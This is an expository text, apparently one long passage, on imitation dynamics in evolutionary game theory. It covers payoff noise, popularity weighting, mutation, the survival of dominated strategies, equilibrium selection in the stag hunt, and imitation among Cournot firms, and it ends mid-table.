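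Proportional copying is unbiased only if its probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so when observations are noisy, Schlag's limit on the copying rate has to allow for every payoff gap people might observe. The largest observed gap in this example is 4, so the highest rate that works is one quarter. At a rate of one third, net copying is 1/6 instead of 1/3, because a gap of 4 would require a copying probability of 4/3, which is more than 1.

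Bell-curve errors have no upper limit, so every rate produces some bias, but the bias can be tiny. With a standard deviation of 3, net copying falls 19% short of its unbiased value at a rate of one quarter, but only about 0.1% short at a rate of one tenth.

### Personal luck and shared luck

So far each observer has made a separate error. In a large population such errors average out, so the shares still follow a predictable path. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, point out that this averaging fails when a shock affects everyone who uses a strategy. Heavy traffic on one road delays all the drivers who chose it. Squirrels that gather more nuts face more danger from predators, but they all benefit at once if the winter is harsh.

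In an evenly divided population that uses the proportional rule with the two noisy gaps above, the share of A rises to 56.25% in one round if each person sees a separate draw of the gap. If everybody sees the same draw, the share rises to 75% or falls to 37.5%. The average is still 56.25%, but no population ends the round at that share, however large it is.

### Popularity as a kind of memory

Shared shocks are central to *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 1993), which studies how people choose between two technologies. In the simpler of its two settings, the same technology is best for everyone. Each season, some people reconsider their choice. They know how both technologies have just performed but ignore earlier seasons, and they may also give some weight to popularity.

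Write x for the share using the new technology. People who reconsider choose it if

its latest payoff advantage ≥ m(1 − 2x)

where m is the popularity weight. If m is zero, only payoffs matter. If m is positive, a technology used by a minority has to win by a margin, while one used by a majority can lose by a little and still attract people. Proportional imitators also see popular strategies more often, but popularity doesn't make them think better of what they see. Students of cultural evolution call a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority conformist bias.

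Suppose the new technology's advantage averages 1 and is equally likely to fall anywhere from −3 to 5, a spread of 4 on either side. The long-run result depends on m:

| Popularity weight m | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both technologies survive; the better one averages 62.5% |
| 2 | Both survive; the better one averages 75% |
| From 3 to just under 5 | Everyone adopts the better technology |
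| Above 5 | Everyone ends up with the same technology, which may be the worse one |

Without popularity weighting, the population never settles, because the better technology has the lower payoff in three seasons out of eight, and everyone who reconsiders then abandons it. With a weight of at least 3, nobody leaves the better technology once nearly everyone uses it, even in its worst season, when its payoff is 3 below its rival's. With a weight below 5, the population cannot settle on the worse technology, because some users still switch when the better one has a very good season.

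A weight of 4, equal to the spread of the shocks, works whichever technology is better and however small its advantage. To choose the weight, people therefore need to know only how variable the payoffs are. Popularity helps because a technology that has done well in many seasons has attracted many users. People who remember only one season can still learn from earlier ones by seeing how many others use it.

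Learning this way is slow. Suppose a tenth of the population reconsiders each season and 10% use the new technology at the start. After ten seasons, its average share is 44% without popularity weighting but only 22.5% with a weight of 4. With that weight, the share keeps growing by about 1.25 percentage points a season, and the technology takes around 62 seasons to become so common that nobody leaves it again. Ellison and Fudenberg likewise find that adjustment can be slow when a superior technology first appears.

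The guarantee also requires the shocks to be bounded. If a season could be arbitrarily bad, no fixed weight would keep the population on the better technology permanently. Popularity weighting is useful only because payoffs are noisy. If the new technology were better by exactly 1 every season, comparing payoffs alone would always lead to the right choice, but a popularity weight of 4 would make people reject it whenever its share was below 37.5%.

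*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) mentions similar results for imitation. Rules that favour common strategies can let a strategy that always earns less than another take over once a majority uses it. Rules that favour rare strategies can also keep such a strategy in use indefinitely.

In Ellison and Fudenberg's second setting, each technology is better for some people. Simple rules can still lead to fairly efficient choices, but popularity is a less reliable guide because a technology may be popular with people with different needs.

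### Why asking fewer people can help

In the 1993 model, everybody knows how both technologies performed. In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning*, Ellison and Fudenberg (1995) consider people who learn only from the experiences of a few others. Those who reconsider ask a random sample of people what they chose and what payoffs they got, then pick the option with the higher average payoff among the reports they have. They can't switch to an option nobody has told them about.

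Ellison and Fudenberg find that everyone is more likely to end up making the same choice when each person asks only a few others. These small samples can also improve the outcome, because the whole population then tends to adopt the better option.

A small example shows how. Suppose A does better than B in 60% of rounds, and in any given round all A users earn the same and all B users earn the same. Half the population reconsiders each round, and each of these people asks N others. When A is rare and has a good round, everyone who reconsiders and has heard of A adopts it. Its share x becomes

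x/2 + (N + 1)x/2 = x(1 + N/2)

The first term covers A users who don't reconsider. The second covers everyone who reconsiders and either uses A already or hears about it from one of N people. When A has a bad round, nearly all of its users who reconsider leave, so its share halves. The same factors apply to B when B is rare, but B has fewer good rounds. In ten typical rounds, A wins six and B wins four, which gives:

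| Others asked, N | Growth of A over ten rounds when rare | Growth of B over ten rounds when rare | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.71 | × 0.08 | Everyone uses A, or everyone uses B |
| 2 | × 4 | × 0.25 | Everyone uses A |
| 3 | × 15 | × 0.61 | Everyone uses A |
| 4 | × 46 | × 1.27 | Both survive |

When each person hears only one report, even A, the better option, tends to disappear when it is rare, because too few people hear about its good rounds. With two or three reports, only A can recover from being rare. With four or more, B also recovers every time, because enough people hear about its occasional successes. If people ask a very large number of others, everyone who reconsiders adopts whichever option won the last round, and A's average share falls to 60%.

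Small samples therefore have much the same effect as a popularity weight. People who ask only two or three others often hear nothing about a rare option, so few of them abandon the common one after it has a bad round. Here, one person is too few for this effect and four are too many, but these numbers depend on how often A wins and how many people reconsider at a time.

### When a worse strategy survives

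In Ellison and Fudenberg's model, people choose between whole options after each round. Mertikopoulos and Viossat study how shared shocks affect populations that follow the replicator equation. They start from imitation of success and add a separate random shock to each strategy's payoff at every moment. Everyone who observes a user of that strategy sees the same shock. Starting from pairwise proportional imitation instead leads to the same equation.

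Their first result is that strict equilibria, in which anyone who deviated alone would earn less, remain stable however strong the shocks are. Stable here means that a population starting close enough to one will very probably stay nearby and converge to it. In the stag hunt, all-stag and all-hare are both strict equilibria, so both remain stable. But the tipping share of three quarters no longer determines which one the population reaches, because a run of good or bad luck can push the population past that share in either direction.

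The second result concerns dominated strategies, which always have a lower expected payoff than some other strategy. A dominated strategy dies out under the replicator equation when there are no shocks. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that it also dies out with shocks if its payoff deficit is always greater than half the sum of the two strategies' noise variances per unit of time. If the shocks are stronger than that, it may survive or even take over.

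Suppose a better strategy is rare, and its number of users rises by 60% in a good period and falls by 50% in a bad one. That number grows by 5% on average, but after one period of each kind it is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 times what it was. The strategy declines in most populations, and a few very lucky ones account for the average growth. The same happens to the worse strategy when it is rare. Strong shared shocks therefore tend to keep whichever strategy is already common from being replaced.

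With two strategies, the ratio of the better strategy's users to the worse one's tends to rise when

payoff gap > (V/2)(1 − 2x)

where x is the share of the better strategy and V is the sum of the two variances. The right-hand side has the same form as Ellison and Fudenberg's popularity term, with V/2 in place of m. Nobody in this population cares about popularity, but the noise has a similar effect.

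If the payoff gap is 1, the better strategy always takes over eventually when V is below 2. If V is 4, its chance of taking over is 82% when it starts with half the population, 40% with a tenth, and 13% with a hundredth. If the gap is zero, each strategy's chance of taking over equals its initial share, however variable its payoff is.

This last result does not hold for biological reproduction. In a 1992 model by Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris, shared shocks such as the weather affect how fast each type multiplies. If two strategies have the same expected payoff, the one with the more variable payoff dies out, because fluctuations lower a strategy's typical long-run growth rate by half the variance of its payoff. Lorens Imhof later showed that this effect can eliminate defection in a prisoner's dilemma. If defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators on average, but only the defectors'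 payoffs fluctuate, a variance above 2 drives them out. Under imitation, by contrast, the strategy with the higher expected payoff always has some chance of surviving.

Strong shocks no longer help bad strategies survive if people have longer memories. Mertikopoulos and Viossat also consider imitators who respond to the total payoff each strategy has accumulated since the start. Dominated strategies then die out at any noise level, and the population can settle only at an equilibrium of the original game. If one strategy earns 1 more per round and the noise in that gap has a standard deviation of 3, its lead after 100 rounds is about 100, give or take 30. After 10,000 rounds, it is about 10,000, give or take 300. The proof requires everyone to know these totals, which is a strong assumption about people who copy because they know little.

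Shared shocks can also help rare strategies, if only a few people respond to each one. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which a new shock changes everyone's payoffs each round, and then one person copies a role model. Each person's chance of being the role model is proportional to exp(s × payoff), where s sets how strongly payoffs matter. Suppose 10% of people cooperate and a shock is equally likely to multiply each cooperator's chance, relative to a defector's, by 2.72 or by 1/2.72. The role model is then a cooperator with probability 23% or 4%, which averages 13.6%, more than the 10% of people who cooperate.

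One person's switch hardly changes the shares in a large population, so the ups and downs cancel over many rounds and this average advantage remains. Wang and colleagues show that the share of cooperators changes at a rate proportional to

x(1 − x)[payoff gap + (1/2 − x)D]

where x is that share, the gap is the cooperators' expected payoff minus the defectors', and D measures how differently the shock affects the two payoffs. The noise term now favours whichever strategy is rarer. If defectors earn 1 more and D is 4, the population settles at 25% cooperators, although without noise cooperation would disappear. A shock that raises or lowers all payoffs equally has no effect.

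## Can copying find a strategy that nobody uses?

People can only copy what somebody is already doing, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero under the replicator equation and every other pure copying rule. A population of imitators can therefore stop changing even when an unused strategy would earn a higher payoff than any strategy in use.

In the two-road example, each driver earns 1 if a randomly chosen other driver took a different road. If everyone takes road A, everyone earns 0. The first driver on road B would earn 1 every time, but drivers who only copy others can't switch to road B because nobody is there to copy.

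This rest point is unstable. When a strategy is very rare, its share grows at the rate π_i − π̄, which is positive if the strategy earns more than the population average. If one driver in a thousand tries road B and everybody uses the proportional rule, the number on road B almost doubles each round at first. After ten rounds 37% of drivers use it, and the population then approaches an even split.

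Some rest points persist despite a few experimenters. In a population of hare hunters, the first people to try hunting stag earn almost nothing and soon give up. Nobody can gain by switching alone, so copying will spread stag hunting only after experimentation has brought it above three quarters of the population.

### Constant mutation

Biologists add new strategies to the replicator equation through mutation, which stands for experiment or error when the members of the population are people. The result is the replicator-mutator equation:

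dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j π_j q_ji − x_i π̄

Payoffs here are birth rates, and q_ji is the probability that the offspring of a j user uses strategy i. If offspring always use their parent's strategy, the equation reduces to the replicator equation. Otherwise the sum can be positive even when x_i is zero, so a strategy that nobody uses can appear.

Bladon and colleagues point out that pairwise copying with mutation does not lead to exactly this equation, even when the same copying rule without mutation leads to the replicator equation. In the biological version, successful strategies have more offspring and so produce more mutants. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* uses an assumption that suits people better. With probability μ, someone who revises switches to a different strategy at random, and otherwise they follow the copying rule. With two strategies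 and a large population, this gives

dx/dt = (1 − μ) × (change due to copying) + μ(1 − 2x)

The last term pushes the shares towards one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, its only effect is to keep a few cooperators in a population of defectors. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* likewise finds that mutation shifts the outcome of that game slightly but can change the outcomes of coordination games qualitatively.

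A little mutation greatly changes the outcome of the stag hunt, which is a coordination game. Suppose that hunters use the proportional rule with c = 1/4. Without mutation, a population of stag hunters keeps hunting stag. If μ is 1%, the population settles at 95% stag hunters, and the tipping share rises from 75% to 78%. If μ is 2%, there is no longer a stable state with many stag hunters, and their share falls to about 3%. This happens because copying never adds more than 1.4 percentage points a round to the share of stag hunters, and mutation switches more than that to hunting hare.

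### Rare mutation

If people experiment very rarely, a finite population has time to settle on one strategy before anyone tries another. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, studied copying rules under which strategies that nobody uses stay unused and every mixed population eventually settles on a single strategy. They proved that as experimentation, or mutation, becomes rarer, the fraction of time that everyone uses the same strategy approaches 1.

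The long-run outcome then depends only on moves between uniform populations. A population that uses strategy i moves to strategy j at a rate equal to the probability that someone tries j multiplied by the probability that this newcomer's strategy takes over (the fixation probability). Interactions among three or more strategies don't matter in the limit, because a third strategy almost never appears while two others are still competing.

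Suppose that 100 people use the Fermi rule and that strategy A is better than B by a constant gap, with β × gap equal to 0.01. A single A user takes over a population of B users with probability 0.0157, so it takes about 64 attempts on average. A single B user takes over a population of A users with probability 0.0058, which takes about 171 attempts on average. If people try each strategy equally often, the population therefore uses A for 171/(171 + 64) of the time, or about 73%.

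Traulsen and Hauert show that the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is the product of the γ_j, the ratios used to calculate them. Here that product is exp(−(N − 1) × β × gap), so the better strategy's share of the time is

1 / (1 + exp(−(N − 1) × β × gap))

With the same payoff gap, this is 52% for 10 people and more than 99.99% for 1,000.

The result also depends on which strategies people tend to try when they experiment. If they try B three times as often as A, the population uses the better strategy 47% of the time, down from 73%. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each of which is the best choice when everyone else uses it. With 10 people, the population uses the second strategy 6% of the time. If its users become a hundred times less likely to experiment, that figure rises to 87%. With 50 people, the same change raises it only from almost zero to 0.4%.

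The choice of copying rule can matter less. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012) obtains the same time shares for imitate-if-better and proportional imitation. If people compare expected payoffs, both rules always move the population towards whichever of two strategies currently has the higher expected payoff. The rules differ in speed, but speed doesn't affect the time shares when mutations are rare.

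*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) shows that, for most games, this approximation is accurate if the mutation rate is below 1/(N ln N), or about one mutation in 460 revisions for 100 people. If each strategy does best when it is rare, mixtures last so long that the mutation rate has to fall exponentially as the population grows. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) finds that the approximation can still predict the most common strategy at higher mutation rates.

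People may also experiment less as they grow used to their situation. *On the occupation measure of evolution models with vanishing mutations* (2026) proves that the fraction of time spent in each state still converges to a particular value if the mutation rate falls slowly enough. If the rate falls too fast, people may stop experimenting while they all use a poor strategy, and then they never leave it.

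### Frequent experiment

People try new behaviour much more often than genes mutate, and this can change which strategy prevails. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) simulates 100 people who play a public goods game in random groups of five. Cooperators contribute 1 each, and the group triples the contributions and shares them equally. Defectors contribute nothing. Some versions add punishers, who contribute and then fine each defector in the group 1, paying 0.3 per fine. In others, people can abstain and receive a guaranteed payoff of 1.

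Someone who revises picks a strategy at random with probability μ. Otherwise they compare average payoffs with one other person, copy that person if they earn more, and toss a coin if the payoffs are equal. The most common strategy depends on μ:

| Available strategies | Rare experiment | Frequent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | Defectors | Defectors |
| Cooperate, defect, punish | Defectors | Cooperators |
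| Cooperate, defect, punish, abstain | Punishers | Cooperators |

When players rarely experiment, punishers can't persist in the second game. Once there are no defectors left to fine, ordinary cooperators earn as much as punishers and can replace them by chance. Defectors then replace the cooperators, and a lone punisher cannot displace the defectors.

A population of defectors can escape that state by abstaining, which gives a higher payoff than a game in which everyone defects. Once everyone abstains, two people who contribute can do better still, and the population moves to cooperation or punishment. It leaves punishment only when a single cooperator replaces all the punishers by chance, which happens once in 100 attempts. The other states end much sooner, so the population consists of punishers 94% of the time.

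When players experiment often, there are always some punishers. A contributor gets back 0.6 of the 1 they pay, so a defector saves 0.4. But each punisher among the other four group members fines a defector, so defection is unprofitable if more than a tenth of the population are punishers. Cooperators then do best, because they avoid both the fines and the cost of imposing them. In a large population with μ = 0.5, the shares settle at about 58% cooperators, 24% punishers and 18% defectors.

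An equation for large populations is more accurate when individuals experiment with strategies often than when they do so rarely. *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) applied the replicator-mutator equation to a similar game and found results consistent with those of Traulsen and colleagues. When experimentation is rare (a low mutation rate), however, the equation has a single stable state close to universal defection, while a finite population also spends time in states where everyone cooperates or everyone punishes.

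### Choosing from a list

People can also consider strategies they have not seen anyone use, as when they choose from a list under the Smith dynamic. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic is similar, but people compare a strategy's payoff with the population's average payoff instead of their own. If everyone were on road A, drivers would start using road B under either rule. But they would have to know the payoff of an empty road, which imitators don't need to know.

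Such rules also have a disadvantage. Many imitation rules eliminate dominated strategies, but rules that can discover unused strategies may let dominated ones survive.

Under the replicator equation, the ratio of a dominated strategy's share to the better strategy's share shrinks at a rate equal to the payoff gap between them. If the gap is always at least 0.1, the ratio at least halves every seven units of time, whatever the shares of the other strategies. The same argument applies to any imitation rule under which a higher payoff always means a higher percentage growth rate.

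A strategy can also be dominated by a mixture of others. Suppose one strategy always earns 1, while two others earn 3 and 0 in some conditions and 0 and 3 in the rest. An equal mix of those two always averages 1.5. In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) proved that strategies dominated by a mixture also die out if, whenever a mixture earns more than a strategy, it grows faster on average. This condition would fail if, for example, growth depended on the square root of payoffs, because the steady strategy would get 1 and the mixture only 0.87. Hofbauer and Weibull also showed that when growth rates depend on current payoffs and the condition fails, dominated strategies survive in some games.

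Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that even a strategy dominated by a single other one can survive under a very wide class of rules. The rules must meet four conditions:

- Small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in behaviour.
- Growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated whenever the shares are changing.
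- The shares come to rest only where nobody could gain by switching.
- If an unused strategy is the best one available, some people start using it.

For every such rule, there is a game in which a dominated strategy keeps a lasting share of the population from most starting points.

Their simplest example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts more from a player's payoff than a win adds. Under the Smith dynamic, the strategies' shares of the population keep cycling. The example then adds a twin of scissors that always earns the same as scissors. People pick both from the list equally often, so their shares become equal. If the twin's payoff then falls slightly, its share falls only slightly, although scissors is now always better. Whenever paper is doing badly, some of its users pick the twin from the list and switch because it earns more than paper, without checking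 whether scissors would earn even more.

The disadvantage can be large. Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated a game with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss. The table gives the largest disadvantage at which the twin still regularly reaches a given share:

| Share regularly reached | Smith dynamic | BNN dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.22 |

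In a milder version of the game, a little innovation was enough for the twin to survive. People followed the proportional copying rule with weight 9/10 and the Smith rule with weight 1/10.

Under these rules, dominated strategies survive only if the shares never settle. People must also respond gradually to payoffs, because a dominated strategy disappears if everyone who revises switches to the best one available. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people would avoid a strategy they knew to be dominated, but argue that they may not recognise one in a large, complicated game.

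### Imitators who keep a worse strategy

Dominated strategies can survive under pure imitation too. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) divide copying into two steps, in which people select a strategy to consider and then decide whether to adopt it. Under the usual rules, people select each strategy with a probability equal to its share. People who meet several others might reasonably list the strategies they see and pick one at random, which favours rare strategies, or consider whichever strategy most of the others use, which favours common ones.

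In one example, people look for a strategy other than their own, so if the first person they meet uses the same one, they meet a second person. They then copy at a rate proportional to the other person's payoff, as in imitation of success. Users of a common strategy often need the second meeting, so they consider alternatives more often than under the usual rule. If one strategy always has a payoff of 5 and another always has a payoff of 4, the worse one settles at a third of the population. The worse strategy survives whenever its payoff is more than half that of the better one.

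This example works because people don't compare the other payoff with their own. If they switched only to strategies with higher payoffs, the worse of two strategies would die out. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that with four strategies and shares that keep cycling, a dominated strategy can survive even under that rule. Its share can stay close to one half if the selection step favours rare strategies. If the step favours common ones, its share can stay close to 1, provided it starts out more common than the strategy that dominates it.

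Their rule, in which people list the strategies they have seen, connects copying with choosing from a complete list. Suppose people pick one strategy from their list and switch at a rate proportional to the payoff gap. If they meet only one person, the result is the replicator equation. As they meet more people, their lists come to include every strategy in use, and the result approaches the Smith dynamic. They still cannot discover a strategy that nobody uses, and they become more likely to keep a dominated strategy.

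## Does copying lead to the best equilibrium or the least risky one?

All-stag and all-hare are both equilibria of the stag hunt. All-stag is efficient, since everybody earns 4 instead of 3. But hare is the better choice for someone whose partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, because it yields 3 for certain, while stag yields 2 on average. Game theorists therefore call all-hare risk-dominant.

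Under the replicator equation, the equilibrium a population reaches depends on how many of its members start with each strategy. In this game, more than three quarters must start with the strategy of the higher-paying equilibrium for the population to reach it. If all starting shares are equally likely, three populations in four therefore end up at the lower-paying one. Mutations can later move a population between the two equilibria, and much of the theory of imitation in coordination games is about how much time it spends at each.

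### Counting mutations

A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive fraction of its time there as the mutation rate approaches zero. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the concept in 1990. One finds these states by counting the mutations needed to move between states. If each person mutates with probability ε, a move that needs k mutations at once has a probability roughly proportional to ε^k. As ε shrinks, the probability of a move that needs more mutations becomes negligible compared with that of a move that needs fewer.

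*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applied this method to a finite population in which the more successful strategy always gains users. Everybody in effect plays everybody else before anyone revises, so people compare expected payoffs. If z of 100 hunters hunt stag, each stag hunter has z − 1 possible stag partners among the other 99 and earns 4(z − 1)/99 on average, which is more than 3 when z is at least 76.

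In a population of 100 where everyone hunts stag, 25 mutations are enough for copying to lead everyone to hunt hare. If everyone hunts hare, it takes 76 mutations for copying to lead everyone to hunt stag. In a population of N, the two numbers are about N/4 and 3N/4, regardless of how fast players copy each other. Because leaving the stag equilibrium takes far fewer mutations, the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare as mutations become rare.

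Which equilibrium is selected does depend on the assumption that everyone mutates equally often, as Weidenholzer (2010) notes in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey of this literature. Suppose contented stag hunters seldom experiment, so they mutate with probability ε⁴, while hare hunters mutate with probability ε. Leaving the stag equilibrium then has a probability of order ε^100, compared with ε^76 for leaving the hare equilibrium, so the efficient stag equilibrium is selected. Adding a strategy that always earns less than another can also change which equilibrium is selected.

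### Two lucky stag hunters

In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) changed what people compare. Hunters meet random partners, and everyone then sees the average payoff each strategy actually earned. Suppose each hunter plays once per round and two of 100 hare hunters switch to stag. They meet each other with probability 1/99. If they do, stag hunting has earned an average of 4 and hare hunting 3, so everybody copies the two stag hunters.

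Chance matches can also favor hare hunting, but much less than they favor stag hunting. If k hunters switch to hare and each happens to meet a stag hunter, the average payoff of stag hunting is 4(100 − 2k)/(100 − k). This falls below 3 only when k is at least 21.

| | Kandori and colleagues | Robson and Vega-Redondo |
|---|---|---|
| Games before each revision | One against everybody else | One against a random partner |
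| What people compare | Expected payoffs | Average realised payoffs |
| Mutations that end stag hunting among 100 | 25 | 21, with the worst pairings |
| Mutations that end hare hunting among 100 | 76 | 2, if they meet |
| Long-run outcome | Hare | Stag |

In both models, the population is finite, mutations are rare, and players tend to adopt whichever strategy did better. Their results are opposite only because the first model averages out the luck of the pairings.

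The efficient outcome also depends on everyone seeing each strategy's average payoff. Under pairwise copying, a lucky pair influences only the few people who observe them. In a large population that compares single results under the Fermi rule, a higher β lowers the tipping share, but never below one half.

Population size also matters. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in very small groups. Among four hunters, a single switch to hare ends stag hunting, because one of the three remaining stag hunters has no stag-hunting partner and their average payoff drops to 8/3. Restarting stag hunting takes two mutations. If everyone adopts the better strategy at the same time, switching in either direction takes two mutations among six or eight hunters, and stag hunting has a clear advantage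 from ten hunters upwards.

In very large populations, the result depends on how many people revise at a time. When everyone revises together, a larger population makes the efficient outcome more secure. The result changes if only one of 100 hunters revises after each round. When two stag hunters meet, one hare hunter can copy them, but three stag hunters can't all be paired with one another, so their average payoff is at most 8/3 and stag hunting stops spreading unless there is another mutation. Even with five stag hunters, it spreads only when four of them are paired with one another, which happens about once in 640 rounds. These pairings become rarer as the population grows. Miękisz proves that, at any fixed low mutation rate, a large enough population that revises this way spends almost all its time with most members hunting hare.

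Playing more games between revisions has a similar effect. If hunters play 20 games before they revise, two stag hunters among 100 must meet each other in at least 16 of them to average more than 3. With a mutation rate of 1%, this is less likely than 25 simultaneous mutations. Two mutations are still fewer than 25, so stag hunting wins if the mutation rate goes to zero before the number of games goes to infinity. Hare hunting wins if the limits are taken in the opposite order. The outcome in an actual population depends on the mutation rate, the number of people and how often they play.

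### Where the one-third rule comes from

Under the Fermi rule, a population can move from one equilibrium to the other when a single mutant's strategy spreads by luck. If selection is weak, the one-third rule applies: the mutant's strategy is more likely to take over than it would be by luck alone, a chance of 1/N, if its tipping share is below one third.

The fraction comes from the sum in the formula for the fixation probability, 1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2…γ_(N−1). When β is small, γ_j is approximately 1 − β × gap_j, where gap_j is the new strategy's payoff advantage when it has j users. The first gap appears in all N − 1 products, the second in N − 2 and the last in only one, so gap_j has a weight of N − j and the early stages of an invasion count most. With these weights, the new strategy's average share is one third. Because the gap is linear in the share, only its value at one third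 matters. Traulsen and Hauert explain intuitively that an invader on average meets its own kind in a third of its interactions.

When a third of hunters hunt stag, stag hunting earns 4/3 and hare hunting earns 3, so a lone stag hunter does worse than by chance alone.

Whether a population spends more time hunting stag or hare depends on the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. This ratio is the product of all the γ_j, which includes each payoff gap once, so the average share of stag hunters across the gaps is one half. Comparing the payoffs at that share shows which equilibrium is risk dominant. Under the Fermi rule, a large population therefore spends more time at the risk-dominant equilibrium for every β above zero. With 100 hunters and very rare mutations, the population hunts hare 73% of the time if β is 0.01 and 99.996% if β is 0.1.

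The two tests can disagree. Suppose that hare still pays 3 but the payoff from a successful stag hunt varies:

| Payoff from stag | Tipping share of stag | Lone stag hunter's chance | Lone hare hunter's chance | Most common state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | Below 1/N | Above 1/N | Hare |
| 5 | 0.60 | Below 1/N | Below 1/N | Hare |
| 8 | 0.375 | Below 1/N | Below 1/N | Stag |
| 10 | 0.30 | Above 1/N | Below 1/N | Stag |

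In the two middle rows, a lone newcomer to either equilibrium is less likely to take over than the 1/N expected from luck alone. The payoff from stag hunting must exceed 6 for stag hunting to prevail in the long run, and 9 for a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over to exceed 1/N.

### How long the long run takes

Predictions about the long run are of little use if a population almost never leaves the equilibrium it is in. Suppose that, as in the model of Kandori and colleagues, everyone adopts the strategy with the higher expected payoff in each round, except that each hunter has a 1% chance of mutating, which means doing the opposite. Ten stag hunters abandon stag hunting when three or more of them mutate in the same round, which takes about 8,800 rounds on average. A hundred stag hunters need at least 25 mutations at once, which takes about 10^27 rounds on average. At one round per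 second, that is more than a billion times the age of the universe.

For a population like that, the starting share of stag hunters predicts behavior much better than stochastic stability does. A hundred people who hunt stag today will keep hunting stag for any period of practical interest, even though the theory predicts that they will eventually spend nearly all their time hunting hare.

Waiting times are shorter in some of the other models. With the same mutation rate and 100 hunters who compare average realised payoffs after a single game, hare hunting ends after about 535 rounds on average. Under the Fermi rule, about one hare mutant in 120 takes over a population of 99 stag hunters when β is 0.1, but only about one in 1.8 million does when β is 1.

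Local interaction can also speed up convergence. Weidenholzer describes a model by Glenn Ellison in which people stand in a circle and play only with their neighbours. They know the game and choose the best reply to what their neighbours did last. In the stag hunt, somebody with one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so chooses hare. Two adjacent hare hunters are therefore enough to convert the people on either side of them, then the next two, and so on, until a circle of 100 is converted after 49 rounds. A larger circle takes longer to convert, but starting the process takes no more mutations.

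### Who meets whom, and who observes whom

In Ellison's model, players arranged in a circle choose their best reply, and hare hunting spreads. Players who imitate others in the same circle can spread stag hunting instead, if they observe players far enough away.

Suppose everyone plays with the two people next to them, then copies whoever had the highest average payoff among the people they observe, including themselves. Three stag hunters stand in a row among hare hunters. The middle one has two stag neighbours and earns 4, while the two at the ends earn 2 and the hare hunters earn 3. If people observe only the neighbours they play with, the stag hunters at the ends copy the middle one and keep hunting stag. The only stag hunter each adjacent hare hunter sees earned 2, so stag hunting doesn't spread.

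If people can instead see two places in each direction, those hare hunters also see the person in the middle earning 4, and they switch. The group grows by two each round until everyone hunts stag. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters now sees people earning 4 and switches back. Stag hunting takes three mutations to start, but ending it in a circle of 100 takes at least 34, because enough people have to mutate that no three neighbouring stag hunters remain.

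*Contagion and Efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2008) proves a general version for arbitrary networks. If people interact locally enough and information travels far enough, only the efficient strategy can spread from a small group to the whole population, even when the alternative is risk-dominant. Local interaction ensures that stag hunters meet one another, which they need to do well, and the wider flow of information lets others see their success and copy them.

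*The Dynamics of Norms and Convention under Random Matching* (Ille, 2014) also finds that people on a grid who copy their most successful neighbour are, under certain conditions, very likely to settle on the efficient convention. But people who interact locally may not settle on any single convention. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (2022) finds that when the two strategies are equally good, people on a network coordinate only if they have enough connections.

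Khan (2013), in *Coordination under Global Random Interaction and Local Imitation*, considers the reverse case, in which people may play with anybody but observe only their contacts. They copy the most successful person they see. Two stag hunters who meet earn the highest possible payoff, so their contacts may copy them, and the contacts of those contacts may then do the same. The efficient equilibrium is always stochastically stable in this model, although the risk-dominant one can be too. Khan proves that only the efficient one is stable if everyone observes at least four others, or if everyone observes the same number.

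If hunters see everyone's results, copying the best individual result protects stag hunting even better than comparing averages does. One successful pair is enough to keep everyone hunting stag, so among 100 hunters, stag hunting can die out only if at least 50 switch to hare and every remaining stag hunter meets one of them. But the rule would also favour a risky strategy that seldom succeeds. It works well here because everybody could earn the best result, 4, by hunting stag together.

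### Copying the most profitable rival

In the stag hunt, imitators end up at one equilibrium or the other. When people copy their direct competitors, they can leave an equilibrium even though nobody gains by it.

The standard example is a Cournot market, in which several firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In 1997 Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that identical firms that copy the most profitable firm in their market, and occasionally experiment, end up at the competitive outcome, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call this outcome Walrasian. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) explain the mechanism in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*.

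Suppose that three firms have a cost of 10 per unit and that the price is 130 minus total output. They would earn the most together by producing 20 each, which gives each a profit of 1,200. The Nash equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing its output alone, is 30 each, with a profit of 900. At 40 each, the price is 10 and nobody makes a profit. The table shows what happens when one firm experiments:

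| Output of each firm | One firm switches to | Its profit changes | Each rival's profit changes | Do the rivals copy it? |
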